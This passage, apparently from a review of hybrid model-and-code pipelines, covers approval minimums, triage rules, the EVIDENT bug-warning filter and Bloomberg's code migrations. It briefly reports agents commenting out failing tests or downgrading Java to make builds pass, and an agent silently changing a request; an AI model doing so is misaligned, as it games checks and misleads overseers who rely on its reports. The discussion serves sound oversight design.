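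In one run with the minimum in force, code raised the approval level that Qwen2.5 had chosen for 143 of 166 employees. The level rose from "enhanced" to human approval for 43 of them and from "standard" to "enhanced" for 100. The model's choice took effect for the other 23 employees.

### What the model adds to the rules

The fixed rules alone made every approval decision correctly, and Pacella and colleagues acknowledge that the pipeline doesn't need a model for this choice. They also acknowledge that the fixed rules, the minimum and the correct answers all come from the same policy, which guarantees full recall (catching all 43 cases). If the policy had wrongly left out contractors, all three would have left them out, and recall would still have been 100%.

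The main finding is therefore how the models behaved without the minimum, and a missing rule explains that behaviour more simply than disregard for policy. The prompt included an instruction to prefer conservative options when a case involved elevated data access, but it did not include the company's rule for when human approval is required. A new member of staff with the same instructions might also have picked the middle option. The test shows that Qwen2.5 could not guess the company's rule, but the study did not test whether it would have followed a stated rule on approval levels.

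The study does have some evidence on whether the models follow a stated rule, because the prompt for the work mode said that the employee's record determined the answer. Qwen2.5 followed this rule for every employee. Code had to correct Llama 3.1's answer for about 38% of employees in the runs without an approval minimum. After these corrections, the work mode matched the record with both models. Qwen2.5 might have done worse with the approval policy, because combining several conditions is harder than copying a field.

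A medical service in India provides a better test of rules against independent answers. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia et al., 2026) describes a system at Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month on WhatsApp. A model extracts symptoms and circumstances from each message, and rules written by clinicians determine whether it is flagged as an emergency. For the test, two clinicians labelled each message themselves. The system caught 81.0% of the 147 emergencies in the test set and missed 28. The clinicians agreed with each other on 83% of messages across the full dataset, so the labels were partly a matter of judgement.

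Jagga and colleagues also tried putting the rules in the prompt and letting the model decide. This caught 83.7% of emergencies, compared with 56.5% when the model had only a list of danger signs. Applying the rules in code caught 81.0%, and the difference from 83.7% is too small to show that either arrangement is more accurate. Most of the improvement came from writing the rules down, whether code or the model applied them. Applying them in code made errors easier to trace, and clinicians have added 48 rules since June 2026 without having to retest the model. The code arrangement also cost about 1.5 times as much per query.

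That system needs the model to interpret patients' messages. Patients write in seven languages, often informally, and a rule about reduced fetal movement can't apply until something recognises that "bachcha move nahi kar raha" describes it. The onboarding records already come as structured fields, so the model has nothing comparable to interpret.

Pacella and colleagues defend the model's role on the grounds that it keeps discretion over role profiles and over approval levels above the minimum. There is little evidence that this discretion helps. Qwen2.5's role profiles matched the fixed rules in only 49.6% of cases and changed between runs for about a fifth of employees, and the study does not show that the differences from the rules were improvements. Processing one employee with Qwen2.5 took 66 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent generating text. The drafted emails and briefs may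 justify some of that time, but the model does not need authority over approvals to write them.

### Why a minimum cannot reduce escalation

Taking the stricter of the model's choice and the minimum cannot lower the approval level the model chose, so the minimum does not prevent needless escalations. A model that chose "human approval" for everyone would satisfy the guarantee while sending 123 employees to a reviewer unnecessarily. Llama 3.1 made 10 needless escalations without the minimum and 8 with it, but the difference reflects variation between runs.

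The review burden looks heavier when counted by ticket instead of by profile. The 166 profiles came from 50 help-desk tickets, some covering several hires, and 13 tickets included someone who needed approval. With Llama 3.1, the pipeline sent 21 tickets to a person, so 8 of the 37 tickets that needed no approval waited for a review that the policy did not require.

A company could also set a maximum, so that the model chooses only between the two limits. Pacella and colleagues leave this for future work. The closer the limits are, the less the model decides, and if they are the same, the fixed rules alone determine the approval level.

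Changing the model can also change the number of reviews. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models a series of prediction tasks and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, though both belong to the same family. Model size did not predict the threshold. If a company replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano and kept the same minimum level of approval, its reviewers could receive far more cases, most of them needless.

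### When the record or the policy is wrong

The guarantee holds only if the record and the policy are correct. Suppose someone enters "medium" instead of "high" for the contractor's data access. "Medium" is a permitted value, so the record passes the first check, and code sets the minimum at "enhanced". The model's proposal of "enhanced" is then accepted. No person reviews the case, and the log shows a decision that complied with the policy. The fallback does not protect against this error either, because it uses the same field.

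A rule can also be too narrow. Jagga and colleagues describe a message about a pregnant woman with a blood pressure reading of 167. The model correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the system did not flag an emergency because the relevant rule covered only patients enrolled as high-risk pregnancies, and this patient was enrolled under general health. Clinicians needed to widen the rule, and no change to the model would have helped.

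In the extreme case, the policy is empty. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a medical triage system with a layer of rules that can only raise a case's urgency, and the database rejects any record in which the layer has lowered it. The list of terms that trigger the rules is currently empty because no clinician has validated one. The guarantee therefore holds, but the layer changes nothing and protects no patients.

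Minimums are harder to compute when the input is ordinary text. Zheng and colleagues built a controller that searched for fixed patterns, such as phrases for dangerous symptoms, and could override the model's choice. It cut missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, but it also escalated 7% to 17% of the cases that did not need it. One pattern for a numb arm matched the words "pharmacy, lot number", which contain "arm" and "numb". In another test, the patterns matched all 30 phrases they were written for but none of 30 paraphrases. For example, they matched "shortness of breath" but not the medical term "dyspnea". Pacella and colleagues avoided both this problem and instructions hidden in text by using only structured fields.

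The company can correct the onboarding policy by replacing the function that computes the minimum approval level, without changing the model or its prompt. Anyone who can replace that function has revision authority over every approval.

### Which constraint gives way

When several rules set different minimums for the same employee, the pipeline applies the strictest. This works because all the minimums are on one scale, but many constraints cannot be ranked this way. Suppose a company tells an agent to have a new supervisor fully working by Monday and to get the manager's approval before granting access, but the manager is away until Wednesday. The agent cannot meet both constraints, and neither is a stricter version of the other.

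In *Who Decides the Trade-off?*, Yamazaki (2026) studied such conflicts with 2,956 probes of two leading models. Without guidance, which constraint a model sacrificed depended on randomness in its text generation. A single fallback instruction reduced the rate of deviation from 84% to 0%, so the models could follow a stated preference. One adversarial instruction then pushed the rate from 0% to 100%. Yamazaki concludes that the principal, here the company that delegates the task, should commit to a trade-off in advance and that a deterministic mechanism outside the prompt should apply it.

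Other designs settle priorities before the agent runs. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, 2026) proposes a logic engine outside the model that applies rules about which policy takes precedence and when someone may waive an obligation. *SARC* (2026), a framework for multi-agent systems, requires the deploying organisation to declare how to resolve conflicts. It forbids agents to negotiate in ordinary language, because nobody could audit the result.

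Rules written in advance cannot cover every conflict, though. In *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, Jones, Wray and Laird (2025) argue that deployed systems will inevitably meet situations in which no action satisfies every constraint, and that agents then need knowledge of the context to work out and justify what to do. This is a good reason to let a model develop options, but it does not show that the model should choose between them.

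How the agent reports the conflict determines whether anyone else can decide what to do about it. *AgentHabit* (2026), a classification of how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that explain a conflict and offer alternatives from agents that silently change the request. In the example, an agent could explain that a Monday start with full access is impossible and propose a limited account until Wednesday, which the company could accept or refuse. If the agent moved the start date without saying so, it would make the trade-off itself, and the company might not find out until the supervisor failed to appear on Monday.

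## Static-analysis warnings filtered by a program analyser

Fixed rules could compute the onboarding pipeline's approvals from a few structured fields, so that step did not need a model, but no comparably short set of rules can determine whether a line of source code contains a bug. Many software companies therefore use static analysers, programs that examine source code without running it and warn about possible errors. To avoid missing bugs, these tools usually treat a path through the code as possible unless they can rule it out, so many of their warnings are false alarms.

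Reading the warnings takes a lot of work. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied the advertising division of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, where more than 90% of the warnings were false alarms. The staff they interviewed estimated that a reviewer spends about ten minutes on each warning. A second reviewer checks a warning only if the first calls it a false alarm.

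### Why dropping a warning is the stronger claim

Tencent's extra review makes sense because the two verdicts need different evidence. To confirm a bug, a reviewer needs only one possible run of the program that triggers the error, but to drop the warning, the reviewer has to rule out every such run. The consequences of a mistake also differ, since a false alarm that stays in the queue takes up somebody's time, while a real bug that leaves it may stay in the code for years because nobody has a reason to look there again.

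A language model can write a plausible explanation of why code is safe, but the explanation may omit a case in which the code fails. A sound static analyser accounts for every value that each variable could take, and overestimates the set of values where it cannot be exact. If it finds that an error is impossible, that error cannot occur in the program it analysed.

The size of real programs makes it difficult to filter warnings. On the Linux kernel, a fast analysis is too imprecise to rule out most false alarms, and a precise one takes too long. But analysing a small part of the code precisely is often enough. For example, if the code checks an index just before using it, the analyser may not need to know how the rest of the kernel computed that index.

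*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes EVIDENT, a system built on this idea. A language model assembles the small part but never gives a verdict on the warning. A sound analyser, Frama-C/Eva (Eva for short), determines whether the error can occur in that part.

### A negative number that passes the check

A real bug can look like a false alarm, as one in an Android sound driver did. An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers both overlooked it, although it matches a vendor patch.

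The driver copies numbers supplied by a user into an array with 16 places, numbered 0 to 15. The user also supplies a count, and the driver rejects the request if the count is greater than 16. Otherwise it stores the count in a variable n and writes to places 1 to n − 1. If n is at most 16, no write goes past place 15.

However, the count arrives as a 64-bit number that can be negative, and n has only 32 bits. Suppose the user sends −(2³² − 17), which is −4,294,967,279. This is less than 16, so it passes the check. Storing it in n keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which here has the same effect as adding 2³²:

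−(2³² − 17) + 2³² = 17.

So n is 17, and the loop writes to index 16, just past the end of the array. Sending −(2³² − 100) would make n 100, and the loop would overwrite much more memory. Someone who read the check and the loop but didn't look up the count's type would probably dismiss the warning.

Eva can find this error if it receives the relevant code and the full range of inputs. But a model that prepares the code for Eva might restrict the count to between 0 and 16, its range in normal use. Eva would then correctly find no error in the prepared program, because that program would exclude the negative values that cause the error. The model would have hidden the bug without judging the warning. EVIDENT therefore also has to limit what the model can put into the program that Eva analyses.

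### How EVIDENT builds and checks the small program

EVIDENT starts with a warning from an existing bug detector. The warning gives the place where untrusted data enters, the points it passes through on the way, the line where the error may occur, and the chain of function calls that leads there. Ordinary code converts this information into a standard form, which the model cannot change.

The model then writes a small C program, which Li and colleagues call a harness. The model chooses a function from the call chain as the starting point, and the harness creates the objects that this function expects, connects them and calls the function. The harness uses the original driver code and the kernel's own build settings. The model can look up definitions in the kernel source while it works.

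Starting the harness close to the suspect line requires less set-up, but it skips any checks made by functions earlier in the call chain. The harness then allows inputs that the real program would reject, which may keep a false alarm in the queue but cannot hide a bug.

For numeric inputs, the model has to use a command that makes Eva consider every value the input's type allows. For the count in the sound driver, Eva considers every whole number from −2⁶³ to 2⁶³ − 1. The model decides where an input enters the program but not which values it can take. EVIDENT also rejects harnesses that fill a whole object with zeros, because this could restrict fields the model never examined to zero.

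Three checks then test for mistakes that could hide a bug. The input-range check compares each input's possible values just after the harness creates it with its possible values when the driver code starts. In one harness, the model gave an index its full range but then added a line that stopped the program if the index was too large. This removed the values that might cause the error, so the check rejected the harness.

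The sink-reachability check tests whether Eva reaches the suspect line, or sink. In another harness, the model built an object with the wrong layout. Eva stopped early at an invalid memory access and never analysed the suspect line, which is the only reason it found no error there.

In its path-reachability check, EVIDENT rejects a harness if Eva cannot reach one of the reported points but can reach a later one. One harness left a link to a function empty, so the driver took a fallback route that reached the suspect line but skipped part of the data flow in the warning.

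If the harness does not compile or fails a check, the model receives the error message and can try again a limited number of times. It can also report that it found no valid repair. Once a harness passes, Eva runs a quick analysis, then a more precise one limited to 15 minutes.

EVIDENT drops the warning only if the harness has passed all three checks and Eva has ruled out the error. If Eva cannot rule out the error, the warning stays in the queue. If no harness passes or no analysis finishes, the warning also stays and is marked "unresolved".

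### Results on 200 kernel warnings

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. They compared it with two systems in which the model decides. BugLens, an earlier filter by some of the same researchers, retrieves relevant code and guides the model through reasoning steps. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could search the complete kernel source. The researchers also ran Codex with an extra instruction to prioritize not missing bugs and to keep a warning when uncertain.

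| Model | System | False alarms dropped, of 160 | Bugs dropped, of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, told to avoid misses | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | EVIDENT | 98 | 0 | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BugLens | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | EVIDENT | 94 | 0 | 67.0% |
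| GLM-5.1 | BugLens | 132 | 17 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | EVIDENT | 78 | 0 | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | BugLens | 28 | 4 | 32.0% |

EVIDENT dropped no confirmed bug with any of the four models. With GPT-5.5, it left 98 of the 200 warnings for people to read. The extra instruction to Codex was worthwhile, since with it Codex kept seven more bugs and only one more false alarm. But Codex still dropped more than a quarter of the bugs.

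With GPT-5.5, the systems in which the model decided were 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate than EVIDENT. But accuracy counts dropping a real bug and keeping a false alarm as equal mistakes, and a program that dropped all 200 warnings would score 80%, better than every system in the table. Du and colleagues found that LineVul, an older trained model, reached 76% accuracy at Tencent by calling every warning a false alarm.

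It makes more sense to compare the harm from the two mistakes, as with the calls to students. With GPT-5.5, BugLens spared reviewers 25 more false alarms than EVIDENT did but hid 14 bugs. It is the better choice only if a hidden bug does less than about 1.8 times (25/14) as much harm as having to read a false alarm. Two rounds of review take 20 minutes at Tencent, so the threshold is about 36 minutes of work per hidden bug, and a memory error in a phone's kernel can easily do more harm than that.

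Weaker models made EVIDENT less useful because they left more warnings unresolved, but they did not make it less safe in this test. With GPT-5.4 mini, 47 warnings stayed unresolved, but only one did with GPT-5.5. The other two models fell in between, at 23 for GLM-5.1 and 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With every model, EVIDENT dropped 64% to 68% of the false alarms it finished analysing. Six of the unresolved outcomes were for confirmed bugs, all with the three weaker models. In each case, the model could not repair a harness that had failed a check, so EVIDENT kept the warning.

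With GPT-5.4 mini, EVIDENT did better than BugLens on false alarms as well. One false alarm concerned a driver that limits a count to one named constant and copies that many values into arrays whose size is set by another. Both constants equal 18, so the copy is safe. In BugLens, the model identified the two constants it had to compare but did not look up their values, and it kept the warning. In EVIDENT, the same model only had to build the harness. Compiling the harness supplied both values, and Eva ruled out the error.

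With GPT-5.5, 58 false alarms stayed in the queue. In 22, the analysed code contained the relevant safety check, but Eva was not precise enough to show that it prevented the error. In 21, the harness replaced a kernel function with a simplified stand-in that lacked some of the limits the real function guarantees. In nine, the harness skipped a check made by an earlier function, and in four it built an object incorrectly. Some of these causes overlap. Better stand-ins might remove many of the false alarms.

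Even with the extra safety, EVIDENT's use of GPT-5.5 cost about $0.50 per attempt at a warning, compared with $1.20 for Codex. But EVIDENT was slow, taking about ten minutes per warning, mostly because of Eva.

### What each restriction contributes

Li and colleagues also removed parts of EVIDENT to see which ones protected the bugs. All four versions used GPT-5.5.

| Input values | Harness checks | Final decision | False alarms dropped, of 160 | Bugs dropped, of 40 |
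|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses them | No | Eva | 116 | 9 |
| Full range | No | Eva | 99 | 1 |
| Full range | Yes | Model | 98 | 4 |
| Full range | Yes | Eva | 102 | 0 |

When the model chose the input values, the system dropped nine bugs even though Eva made every final decision. In eight of these cases, the model had chosen too narrow a range. The narrow ranges also explain why this version dropped the most false alarms, since an error is easier to rule out when fewer inputs are possible. Requiring the full range, with no other change, kept eight of the nine bugs. Giving the decision to a deterministic component therefore gives little protection if the model controls what that component examines.

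Adding the checks and harness repair prevented the loss of the remaining bug. The full system wrote new harnesses, which might have been better by luck, so the researchers also applied the checks and repairs to the old ones, and again lost no bugs. One bug is weak evidence that the checks help, but the six outcomes that stayed unresolved with weaker models suggest that the checks matter more when the model makes more mistakes.

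The version in which the model decides reused the full system's harnesses and Eva's results, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the final decision. GPT-5.5 received both, along with access to the kernel source, and could overrule Eva. It dropped four bugs that Eva had flagged. In three cases it reasoned incorrectly about how C handles integers, and in the fourth it dismissed Eva's alarm because it judged the operation safe. It was also worse at removing false alarms, dropping four fewer than Eva did.

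### How much zero misses can show

EVIDENT missed none of the 40 bugs, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of about 7%. If it missed 7.2% of bugs in the long run, it would still get through 40 independent bugs without a miss about 5% of the time, because (1 − 0.072)⁴⁰ is about 0.05. The four models' runs do not count as 160 independent trials, since all four worked on the same 40 bugs.

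The bugs are also similar. One detector, SUTURE, reported 39 of the 40, all in sound drivers and drivers for I2C, a type of connection between chips. The uncertainty about other kinds of code is therefore larger than calculated. The advantage over the other systems is more certain, because a difference of at least 11 misses on the same 40 bugs with GPT-5.5 is very unlikely to be chance.

Li and colleagues developed the three checks on harnesses that a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote for the same 200 warnings. They made no further changes before the evaluation. The evaluation therefore shows that the checks work for harnesses by other models, but not that they work for new warnings, where models may make other mistakes.

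The checks also do not prove that a harness preserves every bug, because the input-range check tests each number separately. Suppose a harness stops unless a length equals the size of a buffer. Both numbers can still take every value, so the harness could pass, but it excludes the case in which the length is larger and the data overflows. The researchers also assume that the model attempts to build a proper harness. They did not test whether a model could get around the checks to hide a bug deliberately.

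Finally, the count of misses depends on the labels, which come from earlier studies and further manual review. The bug in the sound driver shows that reviewers can overlook a real error. If the 160 "false alarms" include another such bug and EVIDENT dropped it, that miss counted as a success.

### Pipelines in which the model judges the warning

Filters that rely on a model's judgement often remove far more false alarms. Du and colleagues tested several on 433 warnings from Tencent, of which 328 were false alarms and 105 were real bugs. The most effective was LLM4PFA, which some of the same researchers had developed earlier. It uses static analysis to extract the conditions that must hold along a path through the code, then has a model judge whether they can all hold at once. Depending on the model, it removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms but kept only 75% to 88% of the real bugs, losing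 13 to 26 of them.

Tencent expects a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs, and Du and colleagues conclude that some manual review has to remain. They suggest the model could replace one of the two rounds of manual review. A person would still read every warning before it was dropped, and the model's explanation could cut the reading time from about ten minutes to three. The time saved is worthwhile if reviewers still notice when an explanation is wrong, which the study did not measure.

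The strongest evidence for letting the model decide comes from *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025). Its system gives a model each warning with an annotated data-flow trace and a short list of rules for that type of weakness. On 58 warnings from seven open-source Java projects, GPT-5 removed 32 of the 35 false alarms and kept all 23 real vulnerabilities. EVIDENT also had no misses, but it removed a smaller share of false alarms.

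However, with only 23 vulnerabilities, the result is compatible with a true miss rate of about 12%. The mix of projects may also have made the task easier. Two projects contained 29 of the 35 false alarms and none of the real vulnerabilities, so GPT-5 seldom had to tell real vulnerabilities from false alarms within one project.

Iranmanesh and colleagues rank the models by F1, which combines the share of false alarms removed with the share of removed warnings that were false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.910 on an artificial benchmark but only 0.372 on the real projects, where it removed 8 of the 35 false alarms and hid no vulnerabilities. The small open model gpt-oss-20b scored 0.904 on the same projects and removed 33 false alarms, but its other figures imply that it also hid 5 of the 23 vulnerabilities. Gemini is therefore the safer model if the filter removes warnings without review,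 despite its much lower score.

Coding agents also vary widely as filters. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested three agents, each with several models. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 did best on an artificial Java benchmark. Analysers had flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs, and the agent reduced this to 6.3%. But when they gave it the benchmark's 1,411 real vulnerabilities, it dismissed 314 (22%).

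Nearly all the misses were in certain types of weakness. The agent dismissed only about 1% of SQL injections, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command, but 77% of weak cryptography cases and 85% of weak hashing cases. An injection leaves a path of data that the agent can follow, but recognising a weak algorithm takes specialist knowledge. The agent also sometimes treated warnings about weak algorithms as advice on good practice.

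On 50 warnings from real Java projects, GPT-5 with the agent OpenHands recognised 93% of the false alarms but dismissed two-thirds of the real vulnerabilities. The same agent and model did much better on 50 warnings from recent C and C++ projects, recognising 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissing only one of 28 real problems. A team therefore can't assume that a miss rate measured on someone else's code will hold for its own.

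Xiong and Zhang advise against letting these agents suppress warnings automatically, but giving them narrower authority might work. A project could measure how many real vulnerabilities an agent misses in the project's own code, then let it drop warnings about SQL injection but only comment on warnings about cryptography. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and later models may judge warnings better, which is another reason to repeat the measurement for each model.

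### How models treat an analyser's notes

A pipeline could give the analyser's results to the model and let it weigh them, rather than choosing between the two. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how well models do this by asking them to judge C and C++ functions from before and after a security fix, with notes from an analyser added. Some notes were true, while others falsely reported that a missing check was present or that an existing check was missing. The study compared the false notes with true notes about the same operations.

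False assurances did the most harm. The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes but only 64% when given false assurances. In a follow-up with seven more models, false assurances reduced the share recognised by 13 to 19 percentage points for four of them. False warnings about fixed functions did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 model set-ups. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 67% to 79%, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

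The models' answers suggest that this happens because models are more likely to check a claim that something is missing than a claim that everything is in order. By an automatic count that misses some cases, deepseek-chat disputed a false warning in 80% of its answers but a false assurance in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked the same model to check each claim in a separate step, it refuted 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually find either kind of mistake but often didn't check assurances unless asked.

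Rewording assurances as claims for the model to verify raised detection by 18 percentage points on the first set of functions, but the gain was smaller and not significant on new ones. A separate checking step worked better. It listed the claims that the code contradicted, and the model then used this list when judging the function. On new functions with false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66%. A second model, qwen-plus, improved by only six percentage points, which could be chance.

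The false notes were invented, and a model could disprove them by reading a single function. Wrong results from a real analyser may be harder to spot. Most of the models also ran without their reasoning mode, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a pipeline that uses it.

The findings suggest that a model would be a weak safeguard against a faulty harness in a system like EVIDENT. If the harness excludes the dangerous inputs, Eva's finding of no error is falsely reassuring, and models tend to accept such evidence. Models can also reject correct warnings. GPT-5.5 overruled Eva on four real bugs, and in Liu and Gao's separate checking step, deepseek-chat rejected 45% of the analyser's true concerns.

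A project that still wanted to use the model's output could drop a warning only when Eva rules out the error and the model does not contradict that result. If the model contradicted Eva wrongly, a reviewer would lose some time, but the model could not remove a warning about a bug that Eva had flagged.

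## Code migration at Bloomberg with one model step

A code migration moves software from an old tool or format to a newer one without changing what the software does. The changes a model makes in a migration may stay in a company's software for years, whereas the code it writes for EVIDENT is no longer needed once the analyser has run. At Bloomberg, a financial data company, a central team used to publish instructions for each migration and ask every team that owned affected code to follow them. The teams ran into the same problems separately, and they tended to put new features ahead of migrations that had no deadline.

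*Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two pipelines that prepare these changes automatically. Each change reaches the owning team as a pull request, a proposed change to a code repository that takes effect only when somebody merges it. One pipeline was used to move C++ projects to CMake, a common tool for describing how to build a program from its source code, and had about 6,700 candidate repositories. The other had about 1,900 and was used to move Python programs out of a shared environment into packages that each declare and bundle their own dependencies, the libraries they need to run.

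### The five stages

Both pipelines take each repository through the same five stages.

| Stage | Carried out by | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Classify and collect | Code | Assigns the repository to a group with a similar structure and gathers information about it |
| Render the prompt | Code | Fills in a prompt template for that group; the same information always gives the same prompt |
| Execute | Model | Edits the files (Python) or extracts data from the old build file (C++) |
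| Validate | Code | Checks the result and returns any errors to the model, up to three times |
| Describe | Model | Writes the pull request's description, with read-only access |

The model therefore has only one job that affects the code, though it may have to repeat that job after a failed check. Ordinary code does everything that must be reproducible or auditable. The Python tool has about 4,300 lines of such code and 230 lines that call the model, plus 3,600 lines of prompts and reference documents. While working on a Python package, the model can use a fixed set of file and shell tools, but it cannot access the network or leave the repository's directory.

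The central team checks the pull requests in batches for obvious mistakes, and the owning team decides whether to merge them. The description the model writes for a pull request cannot change any code, but it is supposed to include any warnings left after validation. If the model omits a warning, a reviewer could miss a problem.

### Extracting data or writing the change

The old C++ build files follow a well-defined format, so the model only has to extract information from them. It lists the source files, libraries, compiler settings and custom rules in JSON, a text format for structured data. Code checks this list against a schema, which sets out the required fields and their types, then uses templates to turn it into a CMake file. If the new build file is wrong, either the model extracted something incorrectly or a template has a bug. Fixing the template corrects the bug for every repository.

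A schema cannot catch a wrong value of the right type. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to extract answers from documents into a given schema. Nearly all the outputs fitted the schema, but even the best model got only 83.0% of values right on ordinary text. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning where they could. They also scored strictly, marking "United States" wrong where the expected answer was "American", but a build file needs exact names too. Bloomberg's pipeline therefore also builds each C++ project and runs its unit tests before it opens a pull request.

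For one group of 1,877 C++ tasks, earlier work had standardised the build files so thoroughly that a generator could convert them without a model. *SPELL* (2026) describes an approach between using a generator and having a model handle every case. A model produces examples of a migration between two Python libraries, and the system validates them and turns them into a reusable script that can migrate other programs without the model.

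Bloomberg's Python programs were too varied for templates of this kind. They fell into 18 categories, from single scripts with no build system to repositories that mixed Python and C++. So the model writes the migration itself, including the packaging configuration and any changes to the source file layout. An average Python run took 63 turns and 7.2 minutes, compared with 13 turns and 48 seconds for a C++ project.

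Three of the 18 categories, covering 337 of 1,880 tasks, have their own prompt templates, data collection and validation rules. The pipeline opened a pull request for 80% of the tasks in the simplest of the three and for about 55% in the other two. Most of the other tasks in these categories got no pull request by design, because code stops the process when it finds something the pipeline can't migrate safely, such as a dependency it can't identify. The other 15 categories get a generic prompt, and the pipeline labels the resulting pull requests as starting points.

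### How a package can pass every check and still fail

Corchero and colleagues compare the campaigns by how soon a check can catch an error. In a "shallow" feedback loop, a check follows soon after each step. If the model misreads the name of a C++ library, the build will probably fail within the pipeline, and the model can correct the name before the owning team sees anything. In a "deep" loop, only the final use of the software shows whether an early step was right.

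The Python campaign had a long feedback loop. Suppose a program draws charts with a module named PIL, which comes from a package named pillow, and the migration declares the wrong package. The program still builds. The pipeline also runs it with `--help` before and after the migration, but this only prints instructions and exits, so the check passes too if the program loads PIL only when it draws a chart. The error appears after the owning team has deployed the program and somebody asks for a chart. The migration then has to start again from the choice of dependencies.

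Bloomberg tries to prevent such errors before the model starts work. The company records which modules its programs load in production, and code compares these records with the modules named in the source. If a module appears in both, the pipeline specifies the version the application uses in production. A module that appears only in the source may belong to a test or to dead code, so the pipeline gives it to the model without a fixed version. If a module appears only in the production records, another library has usually loaded it, and the pipeline leaves it out. A company-wide table then matches module names to package names.

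The team considers the production records essential but did not measure how the pipeline performs without them. Research on new programs gives this view some support. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) had three coding agents write software for 50 tasks in four languages, and traced which packages the programs loaded. The agents declared packages that the programs never used and omitted others that they needed, and functional tests did not detect these errors. For the same task, agreement between the agents' dependency lists was as low as 7%. Records of past runs also have gaps, since they may miss a module that a program loads once a year.

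A short loop can also let errors through. A C++ project may build and pass its tests with a compiler setting missing if no test depends on that setting. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025), on similar migrations, ranks incorrect changes that pass the automated checks as the most serious kind of failure. They are worse than changes that fail the checks, or no change at all, because reviewers have trouble spotting them across thousands of components.

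### How the division moved

In an early Bloomberg campaign, a model also classified packages. It could put the same package in different groups on different runs, which made failures harder to debug, and calling a model for every candidate was wasteful. The pipeline now looks up each Python package in a table that code compiles from the company's records.

Other classification tasks show similar variation. In *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026) had six models sort 428 issue reports into three classes, and ran each combination of model and prompt three times. On average, all three runs agreed for 89.5% of the reports. If Bloomberg's classifier had been equally consistent, about 200 of the 1,880 Python tasks would have changed group at least once in three runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026),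 two small OpenAI models graded other models' answers and reversed their verdicts at rates of 2.8% and 7.9%, even with the least random setting.

Consistency matters because a package's group determines which prompt, data and validation rules the pipeline uses. A model that chose the group would partly choose the checks on its own work. In one version of EVIDENT, the model hid bugs in a similar way, by choosing the inputs that the analyser examined. The table can also be wrong, but its errors are repeatable.

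The team also moved some work from code to the model. It had spent weeks on code that worked out dependencies from the source, because earlier models analysed them unreliably. After switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, it relaxed some of this preprocessing. If the new model could handle a step by itself, the team kept that step in code only if doing so also made the pipeline more reproducible or easier to debug. The team also replaced its concise instructions with longer reference documents, and found that the precision of these documents now limited the results more than the model's ability did.

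The team always used code to validate changes, and it added checks but never removed any. Its rule was to "expand the LLM's role in generating changes, but not in verifying them". One undetected error, repeated across the company, could harm hundreds of repositories.

Another Bloomberg team first wrote a size limit as an instruction and later enforced one in code. *Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis et al., 2026) describes an agent that makes small improvements to code quality. The agent's instructions asked for changes of about 10 lines, but the median change was 37 lines, and nine of its 39 pull requests had more than 100. The team raised the limit to 100 lines and added a fixed check that rejects anything longer.

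Spotify did give a model a part in verification for a time. After code had built and tested a change, a second model compared it with the original request and could veto it. Spotify reported that, over thousands of sessions, this judge vetoed about a quarter, most often because the agent had done something outside its instructions, and that the agent then corrected itself about half the time. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, Spotify's chief architect, Niklas Gustavsson, recalled that the judge had raised the success rate of pull requests from roughly 20–30% to 80%. But InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports that it also blocked valid changes, and Spotify removed it as the coding models improved, while keeping the builds and tests.

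This is consistent with Bloomberg's rule, since the judge could stop a change but could not excuse one from the fixed checks, but it suggests that the rule is incomplete. According to InfoQ, Spotify's early agents sometimes got a build to pass by commenting out failing tests or moving to an older version of Java. Keeping verification in code gives little protection if the model can edit the tests that the code runs. Bloomberg's C++ design avoids most of this risk because the model returns only data.

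### What the owning teams did with the pull requests

Corchero and colleagues counted the pull requests opened by 30 April 2026 and recorded their outcomes on 30 June.

| Outcome | C++ builds | Python packaging | Both campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) | 729 (31.2%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) | 229 (9.8%) |
| No decision | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) | 1,375 (58.9%) |
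| Total | 2,039 | 294 | 2,333 |

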